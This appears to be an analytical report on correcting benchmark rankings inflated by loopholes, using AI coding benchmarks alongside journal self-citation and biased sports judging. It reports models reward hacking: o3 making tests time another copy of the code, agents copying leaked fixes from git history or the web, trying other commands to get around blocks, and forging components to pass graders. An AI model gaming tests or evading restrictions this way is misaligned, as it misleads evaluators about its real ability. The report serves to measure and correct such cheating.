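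The detector flagged about 30% of attempts on average. Many of those failed the correctness tests, but hacks that passed still made up 18% of attempts, and as many as 30% for some reasoning models such as o3. Most of these patches were not fast enough to earn credit. At the 95% speed threshold, only 1 to 5% of attempts were hacks that counted towards the score, so the detector's 30% rate would overstate the inflation at least sixfold.

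Even so, the ranking changed after the adjustment. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

The reason is that GSO is small and hard. It has 102 tasks, so each success is worth 0.98 points, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, and a hack rate of 1 to 5% is one to five tasks. Few models from 2025 had many successes to lose. In the official scores that Chen and colleagues list, GPT-5 has 6.86 (seven tasks) and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 3.92 (four tasks). Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which calculates pass rates from the individual results, has Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 between those two, and Claude Opus 4 just above GPT-5. All six are within about three points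 of one another.

Suppose a model in second place has nine successes and the next four models have eight, seven, seven and six. If four of the nine are hacks, a hack rate of 3.9%, the model drops to five successes and sixth place. On a benchmark where the same models were ten points apart, losing four tasks would not have changed the ranking.

That drop assumes that each hacked pass counts as a failure, or q = 0. GSO describes its "Hack-Adjusted" column as the score after penalizing detected hacks, which amounts to the same assumption. If the model in the example would have solved two of its four hacked tasks honestly, it would have seven successes and tie for third. With three, it would tie for second. The adjusted score for o3 is therefore a lower bound on its honest score if the detector found every hack.

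Models' places in the ranking also depend on what counts as a hack, because rivals are one task apart and a single judgment can change their order. In the clearest case in the post, o3 made the tests time a different copy of the software from the one it was supposed to improve. Other cases are closer to aggressive engineering. GPT-5 sped up a mathematical function by looking up stored results for one number format, and storing results is an ordinary way to make programs faster. But the prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, included an instruction to make general improvements rather than over-optimize for the specific inputs in the test script, so there is a fair case for counting it as a hack. Shetty and Jain admit that what counts as reward hacking "can be surprisingly ambiguous".

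## Removing the suspect data and ranking again: journals and judged sports

The easiest way to estimate a counterfactual ranking is to delete the suspect parts of each score, recompute every entrant's total, and compare the new order with the published one. GSO's adjusted leaderboard was made this way, by withdrawing credit for flagged patches without rerunning any model. The method works on any record detailed enough to show which parts of a score are suspect.

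For decades, researchers have removed suspect data and recalculated rankings for academic journals, which can raise their rank by citing themselves, and for judged sports, where judges tend to favour athletes from their own country. In both fields, the records usually show where each citation or mark came from.

### What deletion assumes

The recomputed ranking matches what the order would have been without the loophole only if the deleted data contain nothing the entrant would have earned anyway. The loophole must also not have changed the remaining data.

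Deleting suspect data implies different assumptions depending on whether the score is a total or an average. A journal's citation count is a total, so deleting a citation treats it as worthless, just as counting an exploited pass as a failure sets q, the honest pass probability, to zero. A skater's score is an average of judges' marks, so deleting one mark assumes the judge would honestly have agreed with the average of the others. Discarding an exploited attempt similarly assumes the model would have done as well on that task as on the rest.

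An analyst who removes only the suspect data will underestimate the distortion if the loophole also raised figures that look clean, because those figures stay in the recomputed score. For example, deleting only a journal's self-citations leaves in the citations it gained by arranging for another journal to cite it.

### Self-citation and the impact factor

The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. For 1994 the formula was

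impact factor = (citations in 1994 to articles from 1992 and 1993) / (number of articles published in 1992 and 1993).

Nisonger, in *Use of the Journal Citation Reports for Serials Management in Research Libraries* (2000), recalculates the impact factor of *College & Research Libraries* without self-citations. The journal published 70 articles in the two years, and they received 92 citations in 1994, for an impact factor of 92/70 = 1.314. Of those citations, 36 came from the journal itself. Without them, the impact factor is 56/70 = 0.800.

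Removing all 36 self-citations is too harsh, because a specialised journal may publish much of the work on its subject, which gives its authors good reason to cite it. Nisonger quotes Eugene Garfield, the founder of the institute that first published these figures, as calling a self-citation rate of 20% "about normal". If self-citations had made up 20% of the journal's total, it would have kept 14 of the 36, and its impact factor would have been 70/70 = 1.00. In the terms used for benchmarks, q would be 14/36, or about 0.39.

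Clarivate, which now publishes the impact factor, makes the same deletion for every journal it ranks. Its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals whose impact factors it withheld because of abnormal citation patterns, 16 of them for self-citation. For each of the 16, the list gives the share of counted citations that came from the journal itself, which measures the inflation of its impact factor. The list also gives the "distortion" of the journal's rank, which Clarivate defines as the percentage shift in rank within a subject category when it includes self-citations rather than excluding them. A 29% distortion in a category of 100 journals presumably means a shift of 29 places.

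The two figures often disagree, as these rows from the list show.

| Category | Journal | Self-citations | Distortion of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science, testing | *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures* | 52% | 13% |
| Materials science, multidisciplinary | *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures* | 52% | 29% |
| Materials science, multidisciplinary | *Transactions of Famena* | 68% | 15% |
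| Mechanical engineering | *Transactions of Famena* | 68% | 27% |
| Mechanical engineering | *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* | 64% | 43% |
| Chemistry, multidisciplinary | *Russian Chemical Bulletin* | 59% | 17% |
| Mathematics | *Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics* | 49% | 35% |
| Mathematics | *Advances and Applications in Discrete Mathematics* | 75% | 29% |

Removing self-citations shifted the rank of *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures* more than twice as far in one category as in another. Its impact factor and share of self-citations are the same in both, so the difference comes from the journals it is ranked against. Even within a category, more self-citation doesn't always mean more distortion. In multidisciplinary materials science, *Transactions of Famena* had a larger share of self-citations than *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures*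 but moved about half as far.

The arithmetic explains why. Let s be a journal's published impact factor and x the share of its counted citations that come from itself. Deleting self-citations multiplies the impact factor by 1 − x. Journal i, published ahead of journal j, falls behind it when s_i(1 − x_i) < s_j(1 − x_j), which rearranges to

s_j / s_i > (1 − x_i) / (1 − x_j).

Suppose 52% of a journal's citations are self-citations, while its rivals have the normal 20%. Removing self-citations multiplies the journal's impact factor by 0.48 and its rivals' by 0.80, so it drops below every lower-ranked rival whose published impact factor is more than 0.48/0.80 = 60% of its own. If 40 of the 100 journals in the category are in that range, it falls 40 places. A journal already near the bottom can't fall far, whatever its share of self-citations. If every journal had the same share, the ranking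 wouldn't change.

Across all 23 journal-category pairs in Clarivate's list, the correlation between self-citation share and distortion is only about 0.24. It is probably higher among journals in general, because the list includes only extreme cases, whose shares span a narrow range. Still, no one could have predicted how far these journals would move from their self-citation shares alone.

### How much self-citation matters overall

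Nisonger was much more reassuring about journals as a whole. He recalculated the 1994 rankings of all 59 journals in library and information science and all 74 in genetics, and concluded that librarians could use the rankings uncorrected. His results for the impact factor were as follows.

| | Library science | Genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Journals ranked | 59 | 74 |
| Self-citations as a share of all citations | 27% | 11.7% |
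| Journals that kept exactly the same place | 3 | 25 |
| Average movement, in places | 3.85 | 1.91 |
| Journals that moved five places or more | 19 | 11 |
| Journals that moved ten places or more | 4 | 0 |
| Top five that stayed in the top five | 5 | 5 |
| Top ten that stayed in the top ten | 9 | 9 |

*College & Research Libraries* started in first place and lost 39% of its impact factor, but it stayed in the top five because it had been so far ahead of most of its rivals.

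Nisonger's results differ from Clarivate's list partly because Nisonger took every journal in two fields, while Clarivate lists only journals whose citation patterns were bad enough for it to withhold their impact factors. A typical journal in library science moved by about 6.5% of the field, and the smallest distortion on Clarivate's list is 13%. A librarian can learn little about a particular journal with heavy self-citation from an average over the whole field, and can't judge how reliable the rest of the ranking is from a list of the worst cases.

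The choice of outcome matters as much. A writer could truthfully report from Nisonger's library science results either that the same five journals stayed in the top five or that 56 of the 59 journals changed places. Nisonger also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the impact factors before and after deletion, but that compares scores rather than order. Kendall's tau, which compares order, must have been lower. Journals moved about 227 places in total, which by a standard result on rankings means that roughly 114 to 227 of the 1,711 pairs of journals switched order, so tau was between about 0.73 and 0.87. The same reasoning gives 0.90 to 0.95 for genetics.

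Whether those changes matter depends on how the ranking is used. Nisonger was writing for librarians, who weigh a journal's rank against its cost, local use and relevance when they decide what to cancel. A shift of three or four places rarely changes such a decision. A rule that counted only the top quarter of journals would be more sensitive. *Scientometrics*, a specialised journal on the measurement of research, fell from a tie for 11th to 26th and out of the top quarter. *Library Trends*, which had no recorded self-citations, rose from 25th to 15th.

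*Scientometrics* falls by about 25% of the field, well within the range for Clarivate's withheld journals. But deleting self-citations can't show whether its authors cited it to raise its rank or because papers on their subject appeared there. An analyst would have to read the citations in context to find out.

Deleting self-citations does not remove the effect of citation stacking, in which one journal supplies another with citations. Clarivate withheld the impact factors of four other journals on its list for stacking. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the counted citations of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. Of all its citations to that journal, 83% were to articles from the two years that count towards the impact factor. Clarivate gives no rank distortion for these four journals, so the list doesn't show how far stacking moved them in the ranking.

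### Judges who favour their compatriots

In judged sports, the suspect data are the marks that judges give to athletes from their own country. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, studied 21 international competitions. They compared each judge's mark with the panel's median mark and measured bias in units of the usual spread of judging errors for a performance of that quality.

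In men's artistic gymnastics, judges marked their compatriots 0.43 units too high on average, and 0.68 when the compatriot was among the top eight in a final. At that level, 0.68 units is 0.06 to 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which can matter because the best gymnasts are often separated by very little. Women's artistic, rhythmic and aerobic gymnastics showed somewhat smaller biases overall, while acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline showed none.

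To see whether this changed results, Heiniger and Mercier deleted the compatriots' marks in artistic gymnastics finals and recalculated the scores. Organisers mostly avoid assigning compatriot judges to finals on a single apparatus, and only 4 of 740 performances had one. One of those four gymnasts gained 0.267 points, a very large amount, but was far behind everyone else and stayed last. All-around finals need more judges, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a compatriot judge. Deleting those marks changed the ranking in 42% of these finals but changed the medallists in only one.

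Interpreting the 42% requires a comparison that Heiniger and Mercier don't report. Removing any mark from a panel changes the average a little, and in a close field that can swap two gymnasts' ranks. To separate bias from this effect, an analyst could delete a randomly chosen neutral judge's mark from each of the same 330 performances, repeat this many times, and count how often the ranking changed. If it changed in, say, 30% of finals, most of the 42% would have nothing to do with nationality.

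Deleting the suspect scores also assumes that a judge's preference for compatriots has no honest basis. But a judge may share a national taste in style, or know a compatriot's abilities better than the rest of the panel does. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, tested this with 206,983 scores from 172 figure skating competitions held since 2016. On average, judges scored compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.7% of a top score.

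The test uses competitions that draw the starting order at random. A judge's taste shouldn't depend on when a skater performs, but Liu and Shen found that the bonus fell from 1.99% for a compatriot who skated first to 1.29% for one who skated last. They suggest that a judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know how large a bonus will be useful, but can see what is needed later in the competition. If taste and familiarity explain no more than the bonus given to the last skater, at least about a fifth of the average bonus is strategic. Deletion may therefore remove some honest opinion along with the bias.

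### What dropping the extreme marks absorbs

Many sports already calculate scores by dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest, which statisticians call a trimmed mean. This often doesn't remove a biased judge's influence.

Suppose four neutral judges give 8.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1, and the fifth judge is a compatriot whose honest mark would be 9.0.

| Compatriot's mark | Average of all five | Average of the middle three |
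|---|---|---|
| 9.0 (honest) | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 9.1 | 9.02 | 9.03 |
| 9.4 | 9.08 | 9.03 |
| 9.9 | 9.18 | 9.03 |

Trimming limits the effect of an outrageous mark but doesn't remove it. When the panel drops the compatriot's 9.9, it counts the neutral judge's 9.1, which it would otherwise have dropped as the highest mark. A slightly generous mark that still counts raises the score more under trimming than without it, because each counted mark has a weight of one third instead of one fifth.

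Liu and Shen calculated the average effect of one judge's bias on a nine-judge panel's score, assuming that honest marks are normally distributed. A judge with the median bias shifts the trimmed average 97% as much as the plain average, and a judge more biased than 95% of the others shifts it 87.5% as much. The typical bias is small compared with honest disagreement, so trimming seldom removes the biased mark, and when the mark stays it has more weight because fewer marks are averaged.

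Trimming may also change how judges behave. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a snow channel and judges mark them out of 100. Up to 2018, the organisers averaged the marks of all five judges. From the 2018/19 season, they used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks. Across 73 competitions, the average bonus judges gave compatriots fell from 0.37 points to 0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

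There is reason to doubt that trimming caused the fall. The drop of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance. The bonus fell by a statistically significant amount in men's finals, from 0.64 to 0.11, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.48 to 0.47. Krumer and colleagues show that the larger panels could account for at most a 20% reduction, compared with the 66% they measured. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' marks at about the same time, although the spread of marks did not shrink afterwards.

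If judges adapt to the scoring rule, recomputing old results under a new rule gives the wrong answer, because the analyst is applying the trimmed mean to marks that judges gave when they knew every mark would count. The study measures bias in individual marks and doesn't report whether any placing changed.

### When the other judges are not neutral

Comparing a suspect judge with the rest of the panel assumes that the other judges are honest. In some figure skating scandals, they allegedly were not. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said her federation had pressed her to favour the Russians in the pairs event in return for Russian support for the French in ice dance, though she later retracted this. If judges trade votes, a skater with a compatriot on the panel also receives higher marks from other judges.

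Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, points out that comparing judges within one performance then understates the skater's advantage. It subtracts the favours from other judges when it should add them. A little algebra shows by how much. Suppose a panel has n judges, the compatriot adds b points to the honest mark, and each of the others adds v points because of the compatriot's presence. The skater's average rises by

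(b + (n − 1)v) / n.

If an analyst deletes the compatriot's mark, the remaining marks are still v points too high. The score therefore falls by only

(b + (n − 1)v) / n − v = (b − v) / n.

In the skating results from before the 2002 scandal, Zitzewitz found that the compatriot judge's inflation (b) was about three times the other judges' average inflation (v). With nine judges, the true inflation of the score is then 11v/9, but deleting the compatriot's mark removes only 2v/9, or 18% of it. The compatriot's mark accounted for 25 to 30% of the total advantage, and the other judges' marks for the rest. Deletion removes less than the compatriot's share because the marks that remain are also too high.

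To capture the whole effect, Zitzewitz compared each skater's scores when a compatriot was on the panel with the same skater's scores when none was. This doesn't require knowing which judge gave which mark, which was useful because skating's governing body, the International Skating Union (ISU), made judges' marks anonymous after the scandal. It assumes that skaters perform no better when a compatriot is judging. To check this, Zitzewitz looked at the points a fixed formula awards for a programme's difficulty. They didn't rise when a compatriot was on the panel, while the judges' subjective marks did.

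More recent evidence of favours between judges is weaker. The ISU ended anonymous judging in 2016, so Liu and Shen could again separate the compatriot's mark from the others. In a first analysis, the other judges' marks rose by 0.27% of a top score when a compatriot was on the panel. But improving skaters may be more likely to have a compatriot judge, because their results help their federation earn a place on the panel. After Liu and Shen added controls such as past championship placings and choreographers, the figure fell to 0.135%, with a standard error of 0.118, so it may be zero. The increase in the marks for artistic and skating quality remained significant, but courtesy towards a colleague could also explain it.

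This greatly changes how much inflation deletion misses. With Liu and Shen's estimates of b = 1.86 and v = 0.135, deletion would remove about 59% of the inflation, compared with 18% using the older figures. If v is zero, deletion removes all of it. In ski jumping, according to Heiniger and Mercier's summary of Zitzewitz's earlier work, the other judges partly compensated for a colleague's bias, so v was negative. Comparing judges within a performance would then overstate the advantage.

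A biased judge can also help a compatriot by marking rivals down. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant sign of this in gymnastics, so deleting only judges' marks for their compatriots was reasonable there. In the second part of skating competitions, where the starting order reflects the standings, Liu and Shen found that judges marked their compatriots' close rivals down by 0.2% of a top score, about an eighth of the bonus they gave compatriots. They marked down later skaters only while the compatriot still had a chance of a good result. An analyst of skating should therefore delete all the marks given by any judge who has a compatriot in the competition.

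Deleting judges' marks does not remove any bias from officials who don't give marks. In skating, a technical controller supervises the panel that identifies each jump and spin, which determines how many points it is worth. Liu and Shen estimate that having a compatriot in this role raises a skater's total by 0.37% of a top score. The bonus from a compatriot judge is five times as large, but it enters only one of nine judges' scores and so adds about 0.21% to the total, while the controller's effect enters all nine. By this estimate, the technical controller's nationality affects the result more than a judge's does. The estimate is imprecise, however, and Zitzewitz found no such effect in earlier seasons.

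### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

At the Milan Winter Olympics in February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, ahead of Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States with 224.39 (Altoona Mirror, 2026). The French judge had favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, the second part of the event. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won gold if the French judge's score had not counted.

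The published margins allow a rough check. Liu and Shen give the official lead in each part and the French judge's lead for the French couple. If the official lead is roughly the average of nine judges' leads, the average without the French judge is (9 × official lead − French judge's lead) / 8.

| | Official French lead | Lead in the French judge's marks | Average lead in the other eight judges' marks |
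|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm dance | 0.46 | 5.74 | −0.20 |
| Free dance | 0.97 | 7.71 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.43 | 13.45 | −0.07 |

Without her marks in either part, the Americans would have won by 0.07 points, but an approximation that ignores trimming can't settle a result that close. If trimming had already removed 14% of her influence, the most that Liu and Shen's estimates suggest, the French couple would still have won by about 0.16. On this arithmetic, deleting only her free dance marks would have left the French couple ahead by about 0.6. A proper recomputation would start from the marks for each element, because the ISU trims each one separately. But the rough version shows that almost the whole winning margin came from one judge.

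Deleting only the French judge's marks is also one-sided, because an American judge sat on the free dance panel. Liu and Shen estimate that in the free dance, American judges give their compatriots a bonus of 2.6% of a top score, compared with 1.4% for French judges. Five of the other eight judges, a group that included the American, had the Americans ahead in the free dance. A fair recomputation would remove both judges' marks.

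Liu and Shen did something close to this. The ISU draws its panels at random from a pool of thirteen judges, so Liu and Shen recalculated the result for each of the 90,090 pairs of panels that the draw could have produced. If a judge had marked a performance, they used that mark with a small adjustment for the new panel. Otherwise, they estimated a neutral mark and added the biases typical of the judge's country. When they left out both the French and American judges and assumed no random disagreement, the French couple led the rhythm dance on 3.9% of panels and the free dance on 70%. This agrees with the rough calculation, which also put the Americans ahead in the rhythm dance and the French ahead in the free dance.

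With all thirteen judges in the draw, the gold medal went to a different couple in 45 to 57% of cases. Bias can't be assumed to explain all of these changes. The ISU defended the result by saying that a range of scores is normal, and Liu and Shen found that honest disagreement alone would change the winner in about a third of draws. Subtracting that third doesn't isolate the effect of bias, because their calculation treats the official scores as the true quality of each performance, and those scores include the French judge's marks.

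The same calculation changed the women's champion in 20 to 27% of draws, compared with 14 to 19% from honest disagreement alone. It never changed the winner of the men's or pairs event, where the champions had won by more than ten points.

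## Closing the loophole and running the test again

An evaluator can test each language model twice, once with the loophole open and once with it closed. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the loophole inflated the first. This is the most direct way to find out how many exploited passes the model would have earned anyway. It requires at least one extra run of the whole test per model, and it works only if nothing else changes between the runs.

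### Keeping everything else the same

The two runs should use the same tasks, prompts, time limits, hardware and harness, because any of these can change a score as much as a loophole does. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a bare command line, and that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher.

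Evaluators often make several improvements at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. The current version also blocks network access and hides later changes to the code, but the effect of those restrictions can't be measured by comparing old and new scores.

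The analysis should compare results task by task. Suppose each of n tasks has one run in each condition, and let b be the number of tasks the model passed only with the loophole open and d the number it passed only with the loophole closed. Then

gap = (b − d) / n

standard error = √(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a rerun of SWE-bench Pro in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the testers blocked leaks, while 15 failures became passes. If the rerun covered all 731 public tasks, the model's score fell by 171/731, or 23.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

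The 15 changes in the other direction must be subtracted because results also change by chance. When Dan and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, its scores differed by less than a point, but 36 of 642 tasks had different results, 15 in one direction and 21 in the other. Counting only lost passes would have made these chance differences look like a real loss.

Comparing the same tasks removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. In a larger comparison of three models in three harnesses, Dan and colleagues found that task difficulty accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run passed. The model and the harness together accounted for about 3%. They attribute nearly all the rest to differences from run to run, which only repeated runs of each task can average out.

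A pilot can show whether the full experiment is worth running. If the result changes on about a fifth of tasks, the standard error is at most √(0.2/n), or 4.5 points for 100 tasks. That is precise enough to detect a 14-point gap but not a 5-point one. The tasks should be a random sample. The pilot could include the entrant that used the loophole most in the transcripts, its closest rival, and one that hardly used it. If the last one's score also falls, the restriction probably hinders some legitimate work.

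### Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Pro

In June 2026 Cursor published an experiment of this kind. Cursor had an interest in the result because it sells Composer 2.5, one of the models it compared, and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, over public ones. However, Composer 2.5 came out of the study worst.

In SWE-bench Pro, models must make changes that programmers have already made publicly to real software projects. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the answers leaked through both the public web and the project's git history. The git history, which records every change to the project's code, came bundled with the task and included the change that fixed the bug.

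Cursor first had an auditor model read all 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting, without showing it which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus had found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the git history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Cursor then built a stricter harness with a restriction for each channel. Before the model starts, the harness replaces the git history with a single snapshot of the code, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks internet access except to an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programs download their components.

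| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 point |

On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the gaps for Opus 4.8 Max and Composer were smaller.

Opus 4.8 Max beats Composer in both harnesses, and its lead grows from 12.4 points in the standard harness to 19 in the strict one. Composer gained about 20 points more from the loophole than Opus 4.6 did, so any lead of less than about 20 points over Opus 4.6 in the standard harness came entirely from the loophole. Jain doesn't give the scores needed to check whether Composer had such a lead. CAIS measured Opus 4.6 at 56.7% with access blocked to the git history and to GitHub, the main site for public code. If Opus 4.6 scored about the same in both of Cursor's harnesses, Composer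 led it by 18 points in the standard one and trailed it by nearly 3 in the strict one. Because harnesses differ so much, this is only weak evidence that the ranking reversed.

A much smaller rerun did find a new leader. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from ten changes to its own code. Of 339 attempts, 49 had retrieved the real solution. The top entrant, Grok 4.5 running in Cursor's software at its "XHigh" setting, had done so in seven attempts, and it fell to eighth after Superconductor blocked access to the later git history and GitHub. GPT-5.4 in Codex, one of the two entrants that then tied for first, had never retrieved a solution when it could. With only ten tasks, some of this movement could be chance, but the fall of one of the loophole's heaviest users from first to eighth is consistent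 with a real distortion.

### How many of the retrieved fixes Opus needed

Cursor's audit and rerun together give an estimate of q. Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of those, about 401, leaving 236 honest passes. Counting the retrieved passes as failures would therefore give it a score of about 32%. In the strict harness it passed 73.0%, or about 534 tasks. If the 236 honest passes stood, the other 298 came from the 401 tasks it had passed by retrieval, so

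q = 298 / 401 ≈ 0.74.

In percentage points, c is 63% of 87.1, or 54.9. Rearranging e = c(1 − q) then gives the same answer, q = 1 − 14.1/54.9 ≈ 0.74, so Opus would have earned roughly three quarters of its retrieved passes anyway. Removing all of those passes would have given a score of 32%, a far worse estimate of its ability than the inflated 87%.

This assumes that closing the channels left the honest passes and the failures unchanged. If a tenth of the honest passes had failed on the second run, q would be 0.80. If a fifth of the 94 failures had become passes instead, q would be 0.70. The audit's percentages imply that Opus had also retrieved a fix in about 15 to 80 of the failures, depending on how often it used both channels in one attempt. Results for each task would show how many outcomes changed, but Cursor published only totals.

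Jain gives no error rates for the auditor, but its mistakes would probably change q only modestly. If Opus had really retrieved 53% of its passes, q would be 0.69, and if it had retrieved 73%, q would be 0.78. Sampling error has a similar effect. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 14.1-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, which puts q between 0.67 and 0.82.

Dan and colleagues found something similar on the same benchmark, where an unnamed frontier model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so q was about 0.68. Rerunning only the exploited passes takes less compute than rerunning every task, and Anthropic did the same with its eleven BrowseComp answers. But this can make the corrected score slightly too high, because the model gets a second attempt at tasks where it copied after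 failing on its own, but not at tasks it failed without copying.

An analyst can't assume that q is about 0.7 for every model. Jain gives no retrieval rate for Composer. If it had retrieved the answer for every task it passed, its q would be 54.0/74.7, or 0.72, which is the highest value possible. If it had retrieved 63% of them, as Opus 4.8 Max did, q would be 0.56. Opus 4.6 may have had a much higher q. VentureBeat reports that an audit by the company Datacurve found Opus 4.6 passing by cheating in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. If the model cheated about as often in Cursor's harness, its gap of under one point means that it would have passed over nine tenths of those tasks honestly. The small gap could also mean that it looked up fewer answers there.

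### What else the restriction changes

The gap is a good estimate of inflation only if the restriction removes only the loophole. Cursor's harness deletes a project's entire git history, including old changes that a programmer might study to understand a bug. Epoch and Superconductor remove only the history after the starting point of the task, which is a cleaner test of the loophole. The tiny gap for Opus 4.6 suggests that the model lost little legitimate help, but other models may depend more on old changes or online documentation.

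On tests of research ability, turning off web search can lower scores mostly by removing legitimate help. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It scored 24.8% with web search and 15.4% without. They estimated that leaked test material inflated scores by up to 4%, and their detector found that the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three questions. Most of the 9.4-point drop probably came from losing the ability to do ordinary research. Blocking the pages that contain the questions would be a much better experiment than turning off search.

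A restriction can also break tasks. Dan and colleagues checked for this by confirming that the official solution passed every task in their closed harness and that an empty one failed. Closing the loophole can also cause more runs to reach the time limit, because solving a problem usually takes longer than copying the answer. In the same harness, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, though 65 of those still passed. The evaluator should keep the limit the same in both conditions and report how many runs reached it in each.

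Models may also find another way to the answer, in which case the gap understates the inflation. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that stronger models may find ways past its fixes. Cursor calls its network control "best-effort". A package registry may well hold a later, repaired release of the software the model is supposed to fix.

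Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the model, and some agents responded by forging software components they couldn't download. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace but failed when the grader ran in a fresh copy. Closed runs therefore need a transcript audit as much as open ones. Superconductor audited its closed runs and found no trace of the later code, although two agents had tried to fetch more history. Cursor reports no audit of its strict runs.

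The gap also depends on how often the model cheats, which varies with the instructions. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.8 Max found the fix online in 57% of runs. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs in Dan and colleagues' harness, even with the network open. This complicates Jain's conclusion that newer models cheat far more, though the two studies used different setups. To correct a published score, an evaluator has to repeat the experiment with the prompt that produced it.

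Cursor closed both channels at once, so its 14.1 points can't be divided between them. An evaluator deciding which repair to make needs scores for all four combinations of open and closed channels, because a model may turn to one channel when it can't use the other. Suppose a model scores 80% with both open, 79% with only the history closed, 76% with only the web closed and 65% with both closed. The separate effects of 1 and 4 points add up to 5, but closing both lowers the score by 15.

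A test may measure ability badly even after its loopholes are closed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, many because their hidden tests check for details that aren't in the instructions. A model that copies the fix will have those details, but one that writes its own correct solution may fail for lack of them. In one task that Dan and colleagues repaired, the instructions led models to report an application's name as "Sample.app" when the test required "Sample". Opus 4.8 Max may therefore have lost some of its passes in the strict harness on tasks it had solved correctly. With the channels closed, Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired set.

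### SWE-bench's view of the future

The git history had already leaked solutions on the original SWE-bench. Each task gives the model a copy of a project as it stood before a bug was fixed. In 2025, users noticed that the copies still contained later changes, so a model could list them with an ordinary git command and read the solution. The maintainers had written code to hide these changes, but it didn't hide all of them. When they announced a fix, they said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. They based this on a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts.

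In November, the maintainers published a comparison of the submitted fixes with the official ones, ignoring comments and any extra files (SWE-bench, 2025). On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's answers contained the official fix exactly. The highest figure was 13%, excluding one submission whose developers had apparently uploaded the wrong file. These results make wholesale word-for-word copying unlikely, but they are weak evidence about copying in general, because a model can reword a fix it has looked up, and two programmers can easily write the same one-line fix independently.

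The loophole can also affect models during training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on unrepaired tasks tended to look for future changes, which the developers tracked by counting commands such as "git log --all". Such counts can greatly exaggerate successful cheating. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 attempts used git commands, but only 49 retrieved a solution. If training has rewarded looking for future changes, closing the loophole at test time doesn't show how the model would have performed had it trained on clean tasks, because it may still waste time looking for an answer that is no longer there.

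IQuest-Coder-V1 originally scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Its developers tested it again in the repaired official environment, and aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* gives the corrected score as 76.2%. The model lost 5.2 of the roughly 20 points it had gained by copying, so q was again about 0.74.

With both the audit and the rerun for two models, it is possible to check the cheaper corrections against the measured score.

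| Model and benchmark | Published score | Copied passes as failures | Copied passes discarded | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 32% | 71% | 73.0% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 61% | 77% | 76.2% |

Discarding the copied passes gave results within two points of the rerun both times, probably because both models copied fixes on easy tasks as well as hard ones, not only when they were stuck.

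## Checking for contamination with clean questions

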